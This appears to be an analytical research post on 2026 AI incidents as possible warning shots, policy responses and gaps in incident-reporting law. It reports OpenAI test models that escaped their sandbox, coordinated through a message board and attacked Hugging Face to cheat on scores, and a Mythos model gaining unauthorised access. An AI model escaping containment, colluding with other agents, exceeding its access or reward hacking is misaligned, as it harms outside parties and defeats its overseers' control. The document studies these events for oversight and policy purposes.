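In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Everyone depends on water, so this attack came closer than the spying or the data theft to the kind of disruption that ordinary people notice. But when researchers discussed it as a possible warning shot, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Without that evidence, the attack can't be counted as a warning about AI, though it does show that water utilities are vulnerable.

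The Hugging Face incident, also in July 2026, had far more to do with loss of control. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how it began with a test of whether OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models tried to cheat by escaping their isolated test environment, reaching the internet and breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for information that would raise their scores. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and it went to the police before it knew whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people might well have blamed criminals.

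The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents had worked together on the cheating through a message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses several contributing problems, including reward hacking (in which a model gets a high score in ways its designers did not intend), difficult tasks that left the models no safe way out, and the limited reach of OpenAI's safeguards during internal tests.

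All four incidents happened, and as far as anyone can tell, they came early enough for people to respond. The table shows how well each one meets the other six conditions.

| | Spying campaign | Mexican agencies | Minnesota water | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression on the public | Weak, since daily life went on as usual | Weak, since few people could see the damage | Stronger for the utilities' customers | Moderate, with wide talk of a "warning shot" |
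| Sudden and surprising? | AI's independence was new, but spying was not | Hardly, after years of data breaches | Sudden, but specialists expected such attacks | Yes for the public, less so for researchers |
| Blamed on AI? | Yes, by Anthropic | Yes, from signs in the attack | Unconfirmed | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Likely target of anger | The hackers | The hackers | The hackers | OpenAI and its models |
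| Remedy at hand | Better cyber-defence, often using AI | Better government security | Better security at utilities | Stronger containment, monitoring and disclosure |

The Hugging Face incident best fits the idea of a warning shot, although its immediate consequences were limited. It also taught people more than the others about the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The models broke out of confinement, cooperated with one another and attacked an outside company just to get a better test score, not to gain power over people. This fits Carlsmith's earlier suggestion that AI systems would see a chance of success in modest rule-breaking long before they could hope to take over the world. One reader of *Preparing for a warning shot* thought the incident was just what the post had described, and that the AI safety community would have been better placed if more people had read the post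 beforehand.

On the available evidence, none of the four comes close to a major harm event, which requires at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still estimating when such an event would come, so most members probably thought that none had happened yet. The best candidates for one that has already happened are wars in which armies use AI, and the harm that chatbots do to vulnerable users. Each could involve more than 50 deaths in total, but those deaths would be spread over many separate cases in which AI's share of the blame is open to dispute.

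### What prompted the measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a framework for examining the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, for up to a month before release. Companies could choose whether to take part. Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the ban the most significant step the US government had yet taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

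Anthropic and the government gave different reasons for the directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities. On either account, officials were reacting to the discovery of a weakness and a dispute over how serious it was. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result.

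The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. According to the German broadcaster DW, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security problems and address them.

The Hugging Face incident in July can't have been the reason for the White House's framework for examining AI models before release. Trump ordered the framework in June and required officials to finish it by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House met AI companies to discuss it on 4 August, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) noted that the talks followed several incidents in which models had seemingly gone rogue. The July incident may have changed the mood of that meeting.

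In September, a resignation alarmed the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later, Amodei published an essay that called on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces that month's alarm largely to Coxon.

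Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, three weeks after the resignation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. His remark and the timing suggest that public pressure played a part. But the Hugging Face incident had happened only two months earlier and may have made people more willing to believe Coxon, so its influence is hard to separate from Coxon's.

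Coxon's resignation probably frightened more people than any of the four incidents did, but it was not a warning shot by the definition used for the forecasts, because a resignation is not an AI event. Similarly, in the adversarial collaboration of 2023, several worried participants became more hopeful because politicians had started to pay attention without any disaster. People who say that the world will act only after a catastrophe have to explain these cases, though they can reasonably reply that the measures were weak and that only a catastrophe would lead to strong ones.

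### Why small events are easy to miss

If the useful warnings are small, someone has to notice them, understand them and tell others. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide incidents into harm events, which hurt someone or something, and near misses, which could have but didn't. The best-known public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and although outsiders can often see harm, they can seldom see a near miss inside a company. Wei and Heim also find that the databases often lack the information engineers would need to learn from an incident.

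CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed reports in the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm had so far depended only weakly on how capable a model was. Many of the harms involved simple systems built for a single purpose. This finding is a good reason to regulate simple systems, but it is weak evidence that advanced ones are safe. A model's harmless escape from a test may be stronger evidence of future danger than an injury caused by a faulty single-purpose program, even if only the injury enters the database.

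Reporting laws have a similar weakness. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to report even the theft of a model unless it leads to death, injury or damage to property. One exception is that a company must report a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, even if no harm has happened. By contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

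OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face incident. As Booth explains, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others. The 50-death figure is almost the same as the threshold for a major harm event, which the expert panel thought only about 15% likely by 2031. Laws that could collect early warnings therefore do not cover most smaller events.

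Writing better rules is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues drafted their own set, with a provision for near misses, and tested it on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. A state-sponsored spying operation that used AI qualified for a response immediately. But an autonomous agent that pursued the wrong goals qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was one of the three that qualified for neither.

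Another problem is that SB 53 considers incidents one at a time. About 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. Few of their conversations would count as an incident, and the harm doesn't begin on any particular day. European rules partly address this problem by requiring financial firms to group computer failures that share a cause. A similar rule could also help with escaping models, since the recent cases form a pattern even though each could pass for an isolated fault. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a version of Mythos used inside the company had gained access it was not supposed to have, which came to light when a researcher received an email from the model. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down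 another internal model for escaping.

Companies can also overlook warnings that their own staff have seen. Jackson and Ford report that a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. An anonymous employee told Booth that the incident looked to outsiders like a big warning shot, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. The employee said OpenAI always tried to fix the cause, but nobody could anticipate everything a creative AI might do. OpenAI also did not, by default, monitor the test system its models were running on.

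Other dangerous industries have had longer to develop incident reporting. International aviation rules require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame, and the US aviation regulator runs at least eight programmes that let pilots, technicians and other workers report problems voluntarily. Wei and Heim point out that a single reporting system seldom works well for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less likely to admit a mistake. An AI law might therefore need one confidential channel for near misses and another for holding companies responsible for harm.

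Even a well-reported near miss can reassure people. Gwern gives a Cold War example in the comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times, yet some people take this as evidence that the danger was never serious, because no country has used them in war since 1945. Frequent reports of harmless escapes could have the same effect, or could lead the public to stop paying attention, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear in their account of the Lemoine effect.

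### From attention to lower risk

The events of 2026 are good evidence that a warning can get attention even if nobody dies. They don't show that small events work better as warnings than large ones, because there has been no large AI disaster to compare them with. Evidence that any of this attention made people safer is much harder to find.

The June directive kept two models from the public for less than three weeks. If the reported bypass gave people nothing they couldn't get from other models, as Anthropic maintained, switching off Fable protected almost nobody. If the government was right to worry, the checks Anthropic accepted may have made misuse harder. But a safeguard against misuse does little to control a model that breaks the rules without being told to, as OpenAI's did a month later.

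Outsiders can't judge the framework for examining new models because it is confidential. On 9 September a group of organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The terms of the September accord are public, but they rely on the companies to supervise themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could do more if the White House gives it legal force, which it was considering when the accord was signed.

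OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by promising stronger security and monitoring and more work on alignment. These changes address the failure that occurred, which most political responses to disasters do not do. But in the same month, the company dismantled the team that judged whether its models had become too dangerous, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. Unless other staff took over that work, this weakened one of OpenAI's safeguards.

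The models were also becoming more dangerous. In August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of them had "critical" hacking ability, the most serious level on its scale. Better monitoring can lower the risk from each model, but the total risk can still rise because the next model is more capable.

To tell whether the July incident made anyone safer, one would need to know how often models have tried to escape since then, how often monitors caught them, and whether the remedies that worked on one model also worked on its successor. Companies can best collect this information, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require them to disclose most escapes.
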